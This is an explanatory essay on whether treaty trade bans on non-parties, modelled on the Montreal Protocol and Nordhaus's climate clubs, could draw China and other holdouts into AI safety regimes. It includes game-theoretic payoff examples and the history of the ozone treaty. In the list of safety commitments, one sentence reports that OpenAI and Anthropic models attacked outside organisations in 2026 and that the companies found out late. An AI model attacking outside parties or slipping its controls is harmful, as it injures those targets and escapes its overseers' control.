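# Can restrictions on trading with non-participants draw rivals into AI safety regimes?

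## What a non-party trade measure is and why AI policy has taken an interest

A non-party trade measure is a treaty rule that requires member countries to ban or limit trade with non-members in the goods the treaty concerns. The best-known example is in the Montreal Protocol, the agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It opened for signature on 16 September 1987, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's (UNEP) *Montreal Protocol Final Act* (1987). The protocol required members to cut their own production and use of these chemicals. UNEP's *Article 4* also required them to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members within one year of the treaty's entry into force.

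Writers on AI governance have since asked whether the same device could spread safety rules for AI. A group of countries might agree on how developers must test the most capable models, then refuse to import or use models from countries that have made no such commitment. The countries outside might join, or they might sell elsewhere and carry on. China is the most important outsider because its developers now offer models close to the best American ones at far lower prices.

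A country that has accepted a treaty's obligations is a party to it, and every other country is a non-party. Helionor de Anzizu points out in *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023) that a treaty creates no obligations for a non-party without its consent. The economist Scott Barrett writes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that no third party can effectively enforce agreements between countries, so a treaty has to give its members their own reasons to stay in and comply. Members do control their own borders, and a non-party trade measure uses that control to restrict trade with non-parties.

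A holdout is a state or firm that could join a regime but has not. Many holdouts are also free riders, which means they benefit from other countries' restraint without sharing the burden. The ozone layer, for example, shields even countries that did nothing to protect it. But Barrett warns against equating holdouts with free riders. Some countries stay out because they have little interest in what the treaty protects, and he doubts that penalising them is fair. Leakage is a separate problem, in which a restricted activity moves to places that don't restrict it, as when a chemical plant closes in a member state and reopens in a neighbouring non-member.

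### Sanctions, tariffs and export controls

The terminology is loose. OECD's *Trade Measures in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* applies the term "trade measures" to everything from simple reporting of shipments to sanctions meant to change a country's behaviour, and Barrett calls the Montreal restrictions "trade sanctions". His label is reasonable because the restrictions threaten outsiders with a loss. But a punitive sanction in the ordinary sense responds to something a particular government has done, can cover goods unrelated to the offence, and ends when the government that imposed it chooses. The Montreal rule covered the goods the treaty controlled and applied to every non-party. It also included a compliance exemption, which let the parties permit imports from a non-party once their meeting had determined that the country fully complied with the controls and had submitted data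 showing this.

A protective tariff raises the price of foreign goods to favour domestic producers, and a foreign firm cannot escape it by cleaning up its production. A non-party trade measure can be hard to distinguish from such a tariff because both shelter domestic industry. De Anzizu offers a workable test: restrictions on non-parties should match the ones that parties apply among themselves. If they go further, world trade law may treat them as discriminatory or protectionist. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) applies much the same test to AI, arguing that a safety regime good enough for domestic models should be good enough for foreign ones. On this view, calling Chinese open models too risky while allowing American ones would turn safety into "a smokescreen for protectionism".

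Export controls can also be used to keep a rival weak. In a paper on how US-China competition might stand in 2028, the American AI developer Anthropic argues that democracies hold a large lead in computing power and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. A government that restricts chip sales for this reason has no cause to lift the restriction when Chinese laboratories adopt better safety tests, because China would still be a rival.

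In practice the same people often propose both. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that in his September 2026 essay on slowing AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked Washington to halt sales of powerful AI chips to China. Beijing called the plan a Cold War script. Three months earlier, The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate on Now* (2026) had warned that mistrust between the two governments makes it tempting to weaponise safety standards. A holdout that suspects this will put less trust in any promise attached to a trade measure.

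A non-party trade measure can restrict exports as well as imports. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an export control that would let states import the most advanced chips only if they join an international agency and comply with its rules. What ends a restriction matters more than the direction of trade. An origin ban depends on where a product or its maker comes from, regardless of safety, while a conditional ban ends once the maker or its government meets a stated standard.

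One country or bloc can also impose a conditional ban without a treaty. The European Union's AI Act keeps non-compliant AI systems out of the EU market, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) compares this with proposals for treaty-based trade restrictions. A firm can comply with such a rule even if its government signs nothing, which matters a lot to anyone who wants commitments from Beijing as well as from individual Chinese companies.

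### What such a measure can achieve

Negotiators have wanted non-party trade measures to stop leakage, protect industries in member countries, and raise participation. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) shows how these aims were connected in the ozone case. Without trade restrictions, a producer could have moved its plant to a non-party and shipped the chemicals back, with no benefit to the ozone layer. Firms in member countries would have had to pay for switching to substitutes while competitors outside expanded. Under the restrictions, a country deciding whether to join had to consider that it could lose access to the controlled chemicals altogether if it stayed out, while members could phase them out in stages.

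Duncan Brack, in a chapter on the protocol's trade provisions, found that negotiators disagreed about the rule's main aim. Some remembered it as increasing participation, while others saw participation as a side effect of controls meant chiefly to stop industry from migrating. The disagreement matters because a measure may achieve one aim without the others. An import ban can shield members' firms from a country that stays out and keeps producing for its home market and other non-parties. Participation can also rise without reducing the underlying problem. Barrett describes treaties that every country joins because they require so little, which leaves all the members still free riding.

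Leakage can persist under a trade measure too, if the exemption is too loose. The endangered species convention, CITES, allows trade with a non-party that issues documents comparable to the treaty's own permits. De Anzizu recounts that wildlife traders began to route shipments through non-parties to make illegal goods look legal. In response, the parties accepted these documents only from countries that had told the treaty's secretariat which authorities and scientific institutions were responsible for them.

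The same point applies to AI, and it is uncomfortable for advocates of trade measures. A ban on uncertified Chinese models could protect American and European developers from cheap competition without changing how Chinese developers test their models. An industry ministry might consider that a success, but someone worried about dangerous models could not.

### The goods and the commitments in the AI case

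A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. With hosted access, the model runs on the provider's computers and customers send it requests, usually for a fee, so the provider can cut off a customer or a whole country. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the learned parameters (the numbers set during training), and the developer can't cut off access afterwards.

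The Chinese startup Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and, according to Just Security, published the model's 2.8 trillion parameters on 27 July. Users could then run it on their own machines or on rented ones. Ordinary American businesses already use such models. Airbnb, for example, powers its customer service agent with Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to the news report *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

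A safety commitment could contain several things, and they differ a good deal in what they would cost a holdout.

- Testing before release looks for dangerous abilities. Just Security proposes tests for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, with withdrawal from the market if later testing finds a flaw.
- Outside audits put the testing in the hands of someone other than the developer. A bill before the US Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have a federal centre run a network of vetted auditors.
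- Incident reports oblige a developer to tell an authority when a model has done harm or slipped its controls. OpenAI and Anthropic both learned in 2026 that their models had attacked outside organisations, and in both cases the company found out days or weeks late.
- Limits on training restrict how large or how capable a model developers may build, or how fast they may improve it.

Limiting training raises more worry about rivals than testing does, because it gives up capability rather than delaying a release. A country that slows down or tests carefully may lose ground to one that does neither. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said the United States cannot have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to China. Amodei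 (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still calls for a slower pace and warns of a commercially driven race to the bottom. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that states that regulate frontier AI will not want free riders to undermine their rules or their competitiveness, and that an unsafe system built elsewhere could harm them anyway.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* disputes this premise, arguing that safety rules would affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. That seems plausible for pre-release tests and incident reports, but less so for the deliberate slowdown that Amodei has in mind. The case for a trade measure to protect members' industries is therefore stronger for a slowdown.

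The ozone comparison is also limited because the stakes differ. A non-party that kept making the old chemicals stood to gain some sales. Governments that fear falling behind in AI are worried about their military and political standing, and they would weigh any lost trade against that. The idea still has supporters. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) likens import restrictions on uncertified countries' AI to bans on flights from uncertified jurisdictions, and Article VI of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* mentions cutting non-parties off from hosted models.

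### What decides whether the threat works

Four questions decide the matter. What does the holdout lose? Is the threat credible? Does compliance restore access? Can anyone trace the banned good?

A trade restriction can draw in a holdout only if the holdout expects to lose more from the restriction than from joining. A country that sells little to the members, or can find other buyers, has little to lose. It also matters who bears the loss. An import ban on AI models would fall first on developers, but the government decides whether to join a treaty. A developer that offers its model as a free download also has no download fees to lose.

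Credibility is a problem because trade restrictions hurt the countries that impose them. Barrett observes that larger punishments deter more but also do more harm to the countries that carry them out, so threats to use them are less believable. In his account, the Montreal threat was credible mainly because members that let the trade continue would have lost production to other countries (leakage), which gave them their own reasons to enforce the ban. But in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) thinks potent trade restrictions may lack both credibility and legitimacy in climate policy. In AI, the cost to the importing side is already visible. When American officials suggested restricting Chinese models in the summer of 2026, 179 AI companies signed a letter against restrictions on open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them,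 according to Just Security.

A trade ban can persuade a holdout to change its practices only if the holdout believes the change would end the ban. Otherwise, it may as well keep its old practices and look for other markets. A ban based on country of origin therefore fails as an inducement, though it may serve other purposes. Moonshot could submit Kimi K3 to an American or international testing body, but a ban on Chinese models would still apply whatever the results.

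Part of the Montreal scheme failed because some goods were too hard to trace. Customs officers could identify a canister of the controlled chemicals or a refrigerator that contained them, but electronics that a factory had cleaned with them carried no detectable residue. In 1993 the parties gave up on restricting goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. Their experts had concluded, the OECD reports, that detection would cost far more than the benefit to the ozone layer justified. A downloaded model inside a company's software is more like those electronics than the canister, because users may not be able to tell it is there. Airbnb's customers exchange messages with a service agent, and the screen need not show that Qwen produces the replies.

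## How losing trade changes a country's decision to join

Whether a trade ban can get a country to join a treaty depends largely on how many others have already joined. An outsider loses little if one small member stops trading with it, but losing trade with nearly all its partners may cost it more than meeting the treaty's obligations would. Economists model this decision as a simple game in which each government weighs only the costs and benefits to its own country.

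### Ten equal countries

Suppose N countries of equal size are considering a treaty that requires restraint, such as giving up a chemical or testing AI models before release. Restraint costs each member c and gives every country, member or not, a benefit b. Because b is smaller than c, no country gains by restraining itself alone. But c is smaller than N times b, so every country would be better off if they all restrained themselves.

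A country deciding whether to join when k others are members gets b(k + 1) − c if it joins and bk if it stays out. Joining therefore changes its payoff by b − c, which is negative however many others have joined, so nobody joins.

Now let the members ban trade with outsiders. An outsider loses t for each member that cuts it off. The ban hurts members too, and each of them loses s for each outsider. A country that joins k others will face N − 1 − k outsiders, so joining pays when

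b − c − s(N − 1 − k) + tk ≥ 0.

With N = 10, b = 1, c = 4, t = 1 and s = 0.5, the left-hand side is 1.5k − 7.5, which equals zero when k = 5. The table shows the country's payoff from each choice.

| Other members (k) | Joins, no ban | Stays out, no ban | Joins, with ban | Stays out, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | −7.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
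| 9 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

(The last column is all zeros only because t equals b here, so that lost trade exactly cancels what an outsider gains from the members' restraint.)

A country will join if it expects more than five others to join, and stay out if it expects fewer. This leaves two stable outcomes, nobody joining and everybody joining, in which no country can do better by changing its own decision alone. If nobody has joined, the first country to do so would lose 7.5, because it would bear the cost of restraint and cut itself off from nine trading partners. If everybody has joined, a country that left would see its payoff fall from 6 to 0. Every country is much better off when all of them join, but the ban alone does nothing to bring that about.

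### Getting past the tipping point

A minimum-participation clause can help by delaying the treaty's obligations, including the trade ban, until a given number of countries have ratified. If that threshold is seven, a country that ratifies early risks nothing, because it neither restrains itself nor gives up any trade until six others have ratified. Once the treaty takes effect, each of the seven is better off inside than outside, and the remaining three would be better off joining. A threshold set too low would be harmful. If the treaty took effect with three members, each would be 4.5 worse off than with no treaty, and they would probably withdraw.

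The clause delaying the treaty's obligations until enough countries ratify works only because the trade ban creates a tipping point, a level of membership beyond which the remaining countries do better by joining. The clause ensures that membership reaches that level before the obligations begin. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited richer countries' greenhouse gas emissions, had a similar clause but no trade penalty for staying out. Barrett judges that Kyoto's clause did little to change behaviour.

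Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, tested the idea with students at two German universities. Groups of five first played a free-riding game in which their choices did not affect trade. They then voted four times on whether to switch to a linked game, in which contributors and non-contributors lost their trade with each other. Under one rule, one vote switched the whole group. Under the other, the switch needed as many votes as the tipping point, and everyone who voted for it had to contribute.

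The two rules differed most when trade was worth little and the tipping point was four players out of five. Under the single-vote rule, all 20 groups switched to the linked game at the first opportunity, but fewer than half coordinated on contributing. Under the threshold rule, 40 per cent of groups switched at first, and 75 per cent had switched by the last vote. Every player in those groups contributed in the final phase, compared with 72 per cent of players in the linked groups under the single-vote rule. Across both levels of trade gains, there were 18 cases of failed coordination under the single-vote rule, and in 15 of them the group either kept failing or gave up on the linked game.

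Students with identical payoffs are a poor substitute for governments, and the experiment's instructions never mentioned trade. Still, the results give some reason to think that a few countries could prevent a wider agreement by starting a ban before others have committed.

### Whether members will carry out the threat

The ten-country example assumes that members impose the ban, even though each member loses 0.5 for every outsider. If a country is determined to stay out, a member would do better to keep trading with it, and a holdout that knows this can ignore the threat.

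In 1997, Scott Barrett modeled countries that trade with one another and decide how much to contribute to a shared good such as a clean atmosphere. Without trade sanctions, they contribute too little. A credible threat of sanctions can bring about full cooperation if the treaty also has a minimum-participation clause, and in that outcome no country loses any trade. Barrett concludes more generally that a sanction that works well never has to be used. The number of sanctions governments have imposed is therefore a poor measure of how well the threat works.

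The threat of a trade ban works only if it is credible. Leakage made the Montreal threat credible, because it can reduce what members lose by imposing a ban or even make the ban profitable. Suppose a member loses 0.5 when it stops trading with an outsider, but continued trade would let the outsider's unrestrained producers take 0.7 worth of business from the member's own firms. The ban then leaves the member 0.2 better off, so s is −0.2. Members would impose the ban even without a treaty obligation, and the tipping point falls from five other members to two. Barrett notes the irony that leakage worsens free riding when countries act alone but helps a treaty deter it by making the threat credible.

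In AI, the corresponding leakage would be customers switching from member countries' tested models to cheaper, untested ones from outside. That gives governments a reason to enforce a ban, but it would raise costs for businesses that rely on the cheaper models, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

The credibility problem gets worse as a treaty becomes more demanding. If a country gives up 8 by restraining itself, instead of the 4 in the original example, the tipping point rises from five other members to eight. A harsher penalty would lower it again but would be less credible. Barrett finds that cooperation is often hardest to achieve when the possible gains are largest, because those cases need the harshest penalties.

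### Large holdouts and second blocs

Real countries differ in how much trade they stand to lose. A holdout loses less if it can find other buyers, has a large home market, or makes the restricted good itself. Suppose such a country loses only 0.3 for each member that cuts it off. Even if all nine others join, it loses 2.7 in trade by staying out, while joining would mean a net loss of 3 (the 4 it loses through restraint, less the 1 it gets back). It therefore stays out, whatever minimum participation the agreement requires.

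Members also lose more by excluding a large holdout. If the nine members each lost more than 5 by giving up trade with it, they would be worse off than with no treaty. But a large country keeps more of the benefit of its own restraint. The economist William Nordhaus shows in *Climate Clubs* (2015) that, under simple assumptions, a country acting alone will price its carbon emissions in proportion to its share of world output, because it suffers that share of the damage. If the holdout in the example got back 2 from its own restraint, joining would leave it only 2 worse off before counting lost trade, and the threatened loss of 2.7 would be enough to make it join.

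Several large countries can also help one another stay out by trading among themselves. Suppose seven of the ten have joined and the other three trade heavily with each other. If one of the three joined, it would regain 7 in trade with members and lose 3 on balance from restraint, but it would have to stop trading with the other two. It will stay out if that trade is worth more than 2 per partner. The seven members have no reason to leave either, so the world remains split into two blocs. Yet each of the three would gain 6 if they all joined at once, because they would keep their trade with each other. Members may therefore do better to negotiate with the three as a group than to recruit them one at a time.

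Eichner and Pethig (2015) studied two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and in the environmental damage they suffer. Depending on how much the groups differ, the threat of an embargo can be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. In some cases the threat would hold a global agreement together if countries believed it, but members would not want to carry it out. Payments between members can make the threat credible in some of these cases.

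Nordhaus leaves such payments out of his scheme because he thinks they make coalitions unstable. If three countries split a gain of 300 equally, two of them can propose to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and any new split can be overturned in the same way. This is a real problem when countries bargain over the gains every time. It seems less serious for a payment that only covers a poor country's compliance costs, and Nordhaus would exempt the poorest countries from full obligations.

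### Nordhaus's climate club

In Nordhaus's proposal, members of a "climate club" commit to a minimum domestic price on carbon dioxide and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested it with estimates for 15 regions of the world, using four carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and eleven tariff rates from 0 to 10 per cent. For each of the 44 combinations, he used a computer program to search for a set of members that no group of regions would want to change by joining or leaving.

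With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $12.50 and $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2 per cent was enough for full participation. At $50, a tariff of 5 per cent or more secured over 90 per cent of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region. At middling tariff rates, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than the $50 target did, because most regions preferred paying the tariff to cutting their emissions that much. This matters for the design of AI trade measures because a standard that is too expensive to meet can achieve less than a moderate one.

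Participation also varied by region. On average across all the combinations with a tariff, Canada joined in 88 per cent of cases and the European Union in 83 per cent, but China joined in 63 per cent, India in 53 per cent and South Africa in 45 per cent. Regions whose production emits a lot of carbon stood to lose more by joining. In the model, when the worldwide damage from emissions is $25 a ton, the best carbon price for the United States is $28 and the best for China is $14.

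In one of Nordhaus's examples, the United States is deciding whether to join a climate agreement that has a $25 carbon price and already includes the other rich countries. Joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off if members charged no tariff on non-members, but $44.1 billion better off if they charged 4 per cent. Most of the difference, $36.7 billion, is what the United States would gain by charging tariffs on countries still outside. The other $15.6 billion comes from escaping the other members' tariffs.

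Members gain from a small tariff because foreign sellers bear part of the cost by lowering their prices to keep their customers. Nordhaus's answer to the credibility problem is that members profit from the penalty. This works poorly for AI because an import ban brings in no tariff revenue, and a percentage tariff on a free download is zero.

### Objections and replies

The most damaging objection to the climate club is that non-members may retaliate. Nordhaus assumes that countries will first amend trade law to allow the tariffs and to forbid non-members from retaliating. Barrett and Dannenberg reply that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible, because a country holds back from tariffs only while it expects others to do the same. In the ten-country example, if outsiders respond with their own bans and raise a member's loss from 0.5 to 1 per outsider, the tipping point rises from five other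 members to six. Barrett and Dannenberg prove that with retaliation, any tipping point lies above half of the other countries. A country that thinks each of the others is as likely to join as not will therefore find it safer to stay out.

Retaliation doesn't rule out success, though, since universal membership can still be stable. In Nordhaus's example, joining would leave the United States $7.4 billion better off even if it gained nothing from its own tariffs, because it would avoid the other members' tariffs. If foreign retaliation cost it more than that, it would no longer gain by joining.

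A tariff on all goods also raises a problem of legitimacy. Nordhaus accepts that it breaks existing trade law and is not proportionate to a country's offence, but argues that narrower penalties have little effect. For example, the United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so a duty based on the carbon content of imports would barely affect American coal power. Barrett doubts that members have the standing to decide what an outsider owes the world and how to punish it, and he fears that blunt restrictions would start a trade war. He has also pressed for narrower treaties. The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, which he co-wrote, proposes a separate agreement for aluminium, which accounts for about 2 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions, with a trade measure that gains force once enough countries have joined.

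A ban on trade in AI models alone would be among the narrowest restrictions. It is easier to justify than a general tariff because it covers the product that causes the concern, but a country that stays out loses only its AI trade with members. Adding tariffs on cars or steel would increase that loss, but it would also make the measure look much more like an ordinary economic sanction.

Clubs that include only part of the world may also be unstable. In the game with equal countries, a partial club doesn't last, because members leave below the tipping point and outsiders join above it. Nordhaus found a stable membership in 38 of his 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. In the other six, groups of similar size kept replacing one another. With a $50 carbon price and a 2 per cent tariff, for instance, the club averaged 2.9 regions out of 15. Where a partial club lasts, its trade barriers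 stay in place. Nordhaus argues that they cost little compared with the benefits. In one case with two regions outside, the club gained $228 billion a year and lost $0.7 billion to trade inefficiencies. These figures assume modest tariffs and no retaliation, so they may well understate the cost of a split between two hostile blocs.

### Joining and cheating in secret

A government can also join, keep its trade and secretly break the rules. Barrett argues that a treaty's trade restrictions must cover members that cheat as well as countries that stay out, or governments could join to avoid restraint. He adds that members who expect such penalties may try to weaken the obligations first.

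The effect of a penalty depends on who imposes it. Under Kyoto, a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tons had to cut an extra 130 tons in the next period, but it could demand a generous new limit before agreeing to that period. The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets the injured country impose the penalty. After the WTO ruled against steel tariffs that the United States introduced in 2002, the European Union prepared tariffs on American products, including citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

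Barrett also argues that a penalty strong enough to keep a country from leaving will deter cheating without any further penalty, since a country can gain no more by breaking the rules than by leaving openly. That is right if members can see the cheating. Staying out is public, but a secret breach goes unpunished until someone discovers it.

Detection can be added to the ten-country game. The forum post *The AI Regulator’s Dilemma* sets out the algebra for a single AI developer, and the same reasoning works for a country. Let p be the chance that members punish a cheat and q the chance that they punish an honest member by mistake. Let F be the loss from punishment, g any extra gain from the secret activity and h the cost of hiding it. Honest membership beats cheating when

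(p − q)F > (c − b) + g − h.

If all ten countries have joined, a country that cheats gains a net 3 by dropping its restraint and loses 9 if the other nine ban trade with it. When g and h are zero, the threat of a ban deters cheating only if p, the chance that a cheat is punished, exceeds q, the chance that an honest country is punished, by more than 1/3. For example, if members wrongly punish one honest country in ten, they must catch more than 43 per cent of cheats.

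Honest membership, worth 6 − 9q in the example, also has to beat staying out, which is worth 0. Heavier penalties and better detection both discourage cheating, but heavier penalties also make joining less attractive to a country that fears false accusations. Neither is enough if the secret gain is very large. Once g exceeds h by more than 6, a country does better by cheating even if members are certain to catch it, and a government that expects a decisive advantage from a secret AI programme might put the gain well above that.

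## The ozone treaty: trade bans combined with payments

The Montreal Protocol is the closest thing to a test of whether a trade ban can get reluctant countries to join a treaty. It first controlled chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol cans, foam and electronics cleaning, and halons, used to put out fires. CFCs were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and in 1987 American companies alone sold more than $500 million worth of them. The treaty barred members from trading these chemicals with non-members. It also gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the richer members promised to help them pay for it. Almost every country joined, but the largest holdouts did so only after that promise.

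### What Article 4 forbids

The ban on importing CFCs and halons from non-parties took effect on 1 January 1990. Under the 1987 wording published by UNEP, the export ban applied only to developing-country parties, which had to stop exporting to non-parties from 1993. The industrial countries that made most of the chemicals could go on selling to non-parties. The OECD reports that amendments in the early 1990s extended the export ban to all parties.

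An accounting rule also gave exporters a reason to press customers outside the treaty to join. The treaty limits each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, a country could no longer subtract its exports to non-parties, so each tonne it sold to them counted against its own limit.

These bans covered chemicals in bulk. The consolidated treaty text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), excludes a chemical inside a manufactured product unless the product is only a container for moving or storing it, so the bans applied to a drum of CFCs but not to a refrigerator containing them. The parties therefore drew up a separate list of products, which took effect in May 1992. It covered vehicle air conditioners, refrigeration equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation panels and pre-polymers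 (an ingredient of plastic foam). Any party that had not objected had a year to stop importing these goods from non-parties. The parties never wrote such lists for the chemicals they added later. By then the main producers had joined, and the chemicals were due to be phased out before a product ban could begin.

Paragraph 4 gave the parties until 1 January 1994 to decide whether they could also restrict goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics and flash-frozen food. In 1993, the parties decided in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17* that this was "not feasible" at that stage. They asked their expert panel to keep the question under review, so the option formally remains open.

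Article 4 also requires parties to discourage exports to non-parties of technology for making or using the chemicals, and it forbids new subsidies or export credits for plants that would produce them. Equipment for recycling or replacing the chemicals is exempt, so non-parties could still buy what they needed to comply.

### The exemption and the amendments

Colombia received the compliance exemption in paragraph 8 before it joined the treaty. In November 1992 the parties agreed that it was meeting the treaty's controls and had sent in data to prove it. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/17B* exempted Colombia from the trade bans, starting 1 January 1993, until the treaty entered into force there. Colombia joined on 6 December 1993, according to the International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*.

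To qualify for an exemption, Colombia had to comply with Article 4 as well as the production and consumption limits. An exempt country must therefore apply the trade ban to other non-parties, which makes it less useful as a route for their goods. The parties also checked applicants' figures. David Victor (1996) reports in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* that the treaty's Implementation Committee considered data from 22 states and accepted 13 as qualifying.

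Each amendment that added chemicals created a new group of non-parties. Under paragraph 9, a state counts as a non-party for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted. A country could therefore be a party for CFCs and a non-party for carbon tetrachloride, a solvent that the London Amendment of 1990 added. In 1997 the protocol had 163 parties, but only 116 had ratified the London Amendment and 72 the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992.

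This rule matters because the treaty can become stricter in two ways. Elizabeth DeSombre's *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000) explains that the parties can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by a vote that binds every member, including those that voted against it. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The trade ban gave members a reason to keep ratifying. The exemption carried over to amendments too. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists later decisions that applied it to countries that were late to ratify the Beijing Amendment of 1999, including Belgium, Poland, Tajikistan and Kenya.

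Enforcement was sometimes lenient. South Korea exported hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs, an early and less harmful substitute for CFCs) to a state that had not joined the Copenhagen Amendment, sending 37 tonnes in 2008 and 18.2 tonnes in 2009. The parties found South Korea in breach of the trade rule, according to UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXII/16*, but took no further action once it promised to stop.

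Duncan Brack records that negotiators disagreed over whether Article 4 was mainly meant to bring countries into the treaty or to stop factories from moving to countries outside it. The exemption fits the second aim rather better, because negotiators who cared only about membership would have had little reason to let a non-member that followed the treaty's rules trade freely. The OECD found very few documented cases of companies moving production to escape the treaty, but that can't settle the disagreement, because once nearly every country had joined, companies had almost nowhere left to move.

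### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea is the best evidence that the trade ban worked. It exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to its main markets in the United States and Europe. Losing imported CFCs would not have hurt it for long, since its own output rose from 36 per cent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 per cent in 1990, and the OECD thought it could probably have become self-sufficient. The aid on offer was not much of an attraction either, because early estimates of Korean industry's adaptation costs were much higher.

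South Korea joined on 27 February 1992, about three months before the product list took effect. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat records that it ratified the London Amendment in December 1992 and the Copenhagen Amendment in December 1994. The matching trade bans began later, in August 1993 and June 1995. One would expect this timing from a government watching the trade deadlines, though it doesn't prove that South Korea was doing so.

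The OECD attributes the trade explanation to outside commentators and lists other reasons South Korea had to join, including public concern, technical help, the ten-year delay and clear signals from multinational companies that they were abandoning the chemicals. In a Korean account, *Identifying Complementary Measures to Ensure the Maximum Realisation of Benefits*, Lee and Whang (2004) write that the government chose to act early because studies showed the ozone layer thinning faster than expected. They also observe that CFCs had made products unsaleable in most export markets. Officials seldom admit that they have given in to a threat, and concern about the ozone layer and pressure from trade could both have motivated the government.

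The threatened restrictions on South Korea's electronics never became a rule. Circuit boards cleaned with CFCs fell under paragraph 4, which the parties gave up on in 1993. South Korea had joined more than a year earlier, when its officials could not have known this would happen. Evidently, a threat can work while it is still unclear whether it can be carried out. It would be much weaker against a holdout that already knew importers could not detect the goods.

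Taiwan had large export industries too, but it could not join because most governments did not recognise it as a state. The wording of Article 4 left unclear whether the trade controls applied to it. The Department of Trade and Industry's *Montreal Protocol* (1993), a letter to the British Foreign Office, described two options. Britain could keep trading on the ground that Taiwan was not a state and so could not be a "state not party", or it could treat Taiwan like any other outsider and ban the trade. Ian Fletcher, an official in the same department, argued that the protocol did not require a ban but that world trade rules would permit one. He thought governments that restricted trade with other non-parties should treat Taiwan the same way if its CFC policy fell short. Britain took the softer line and asked the European Commission and the other member states to agree that the trade controls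 did not apply to Taiwan, according to *Montreal Protocol* (1993), a British official minute from June of that year.

Taiwan phased out CFCs and halons anyway, under its own regulations. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Taiwan adopts new regulations on HFCs to comply with the Kigali Amendment* reports that it has since adopted limits on a newer group of refrigerants, in line with the protocol's latest amendment. Fear of a ban may well have played a part, since exporters could not know which reading of the text would prevail. But Taiwanese firms also had the same cheap substitutes as everyone else. Taiwan could not clearly rely on the exemption in paragraph 8, because the exemption, like the ban, refers only to states. An AI agreement meant to reward companies in a country that refuses to sign would need to provide for them expressly.

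### China, India and the Multilateral Fund

The trade ban put far less pressure on China and India, which could make their own CFCs. DeSombre adds that if such producers stayed out of the treaty, a rival trading bloc could form around them.

Before the parties met in London in June 1990, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users among developing countries to have joined. The trade ban was already in force for imports and the ten-year grace period was on offer, so the two together had not been enough. Forecasts at the time were that China and India would consume a third of the world's CFCs by 2008. Both governments said they would join only if they received adequate financial help. They regarded ozone depletion as a problem that rich countries had created, and they did not want solving it to slow their development.

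The London meeting created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the "agreed incremental costs" of complying, meaning the extra expense of doing without the chemicals. Its budget for 1991 to 1993 was $160 million, plus another $80 million to cover the accession of China and India. Treaties are unlikely to come closer than this to an open side payment. China joined on 14 June 1991 and India in 1992.

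The OECD considers it impossible to separate the effects of the money and the trade ban, but it suggests that the fund first brought in China and India, and that their accession then shrank the market outside the treaty so much that nearly every other country was better off joining. In the terms of the ten-country example, the payments carried membership past the tipping point, and the trade ban then drew in nearly all the remaining countries. This seems the most plausible reading of the dates, and it implies that the ban alone might have left China and India, both large producers, outside indefinitely.

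The fund's design helped make it acceptable. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its Executive Committee, and any vote needs a majority of each group. The United States at first opposed the fund because it feared a precedent for other environmental treaties, and according to DeSombre, later agreements did copy the idea. But companies in donor countries also gained, because much of the money was spent on their equipment, chemicals and expertise. By early 1999 donors had paid in more than $847 million, and the committee had approved nearly 3,000 projects.

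The parties could also withhold money from members. To keep receiving funding, countries had to report baseline figures for consumption. When Mauritania repeatedly failed to report, the Implementation Committee recommended withdrawing the status that entitled it to aid. Mauritania sent the figures within days, according to Victor.

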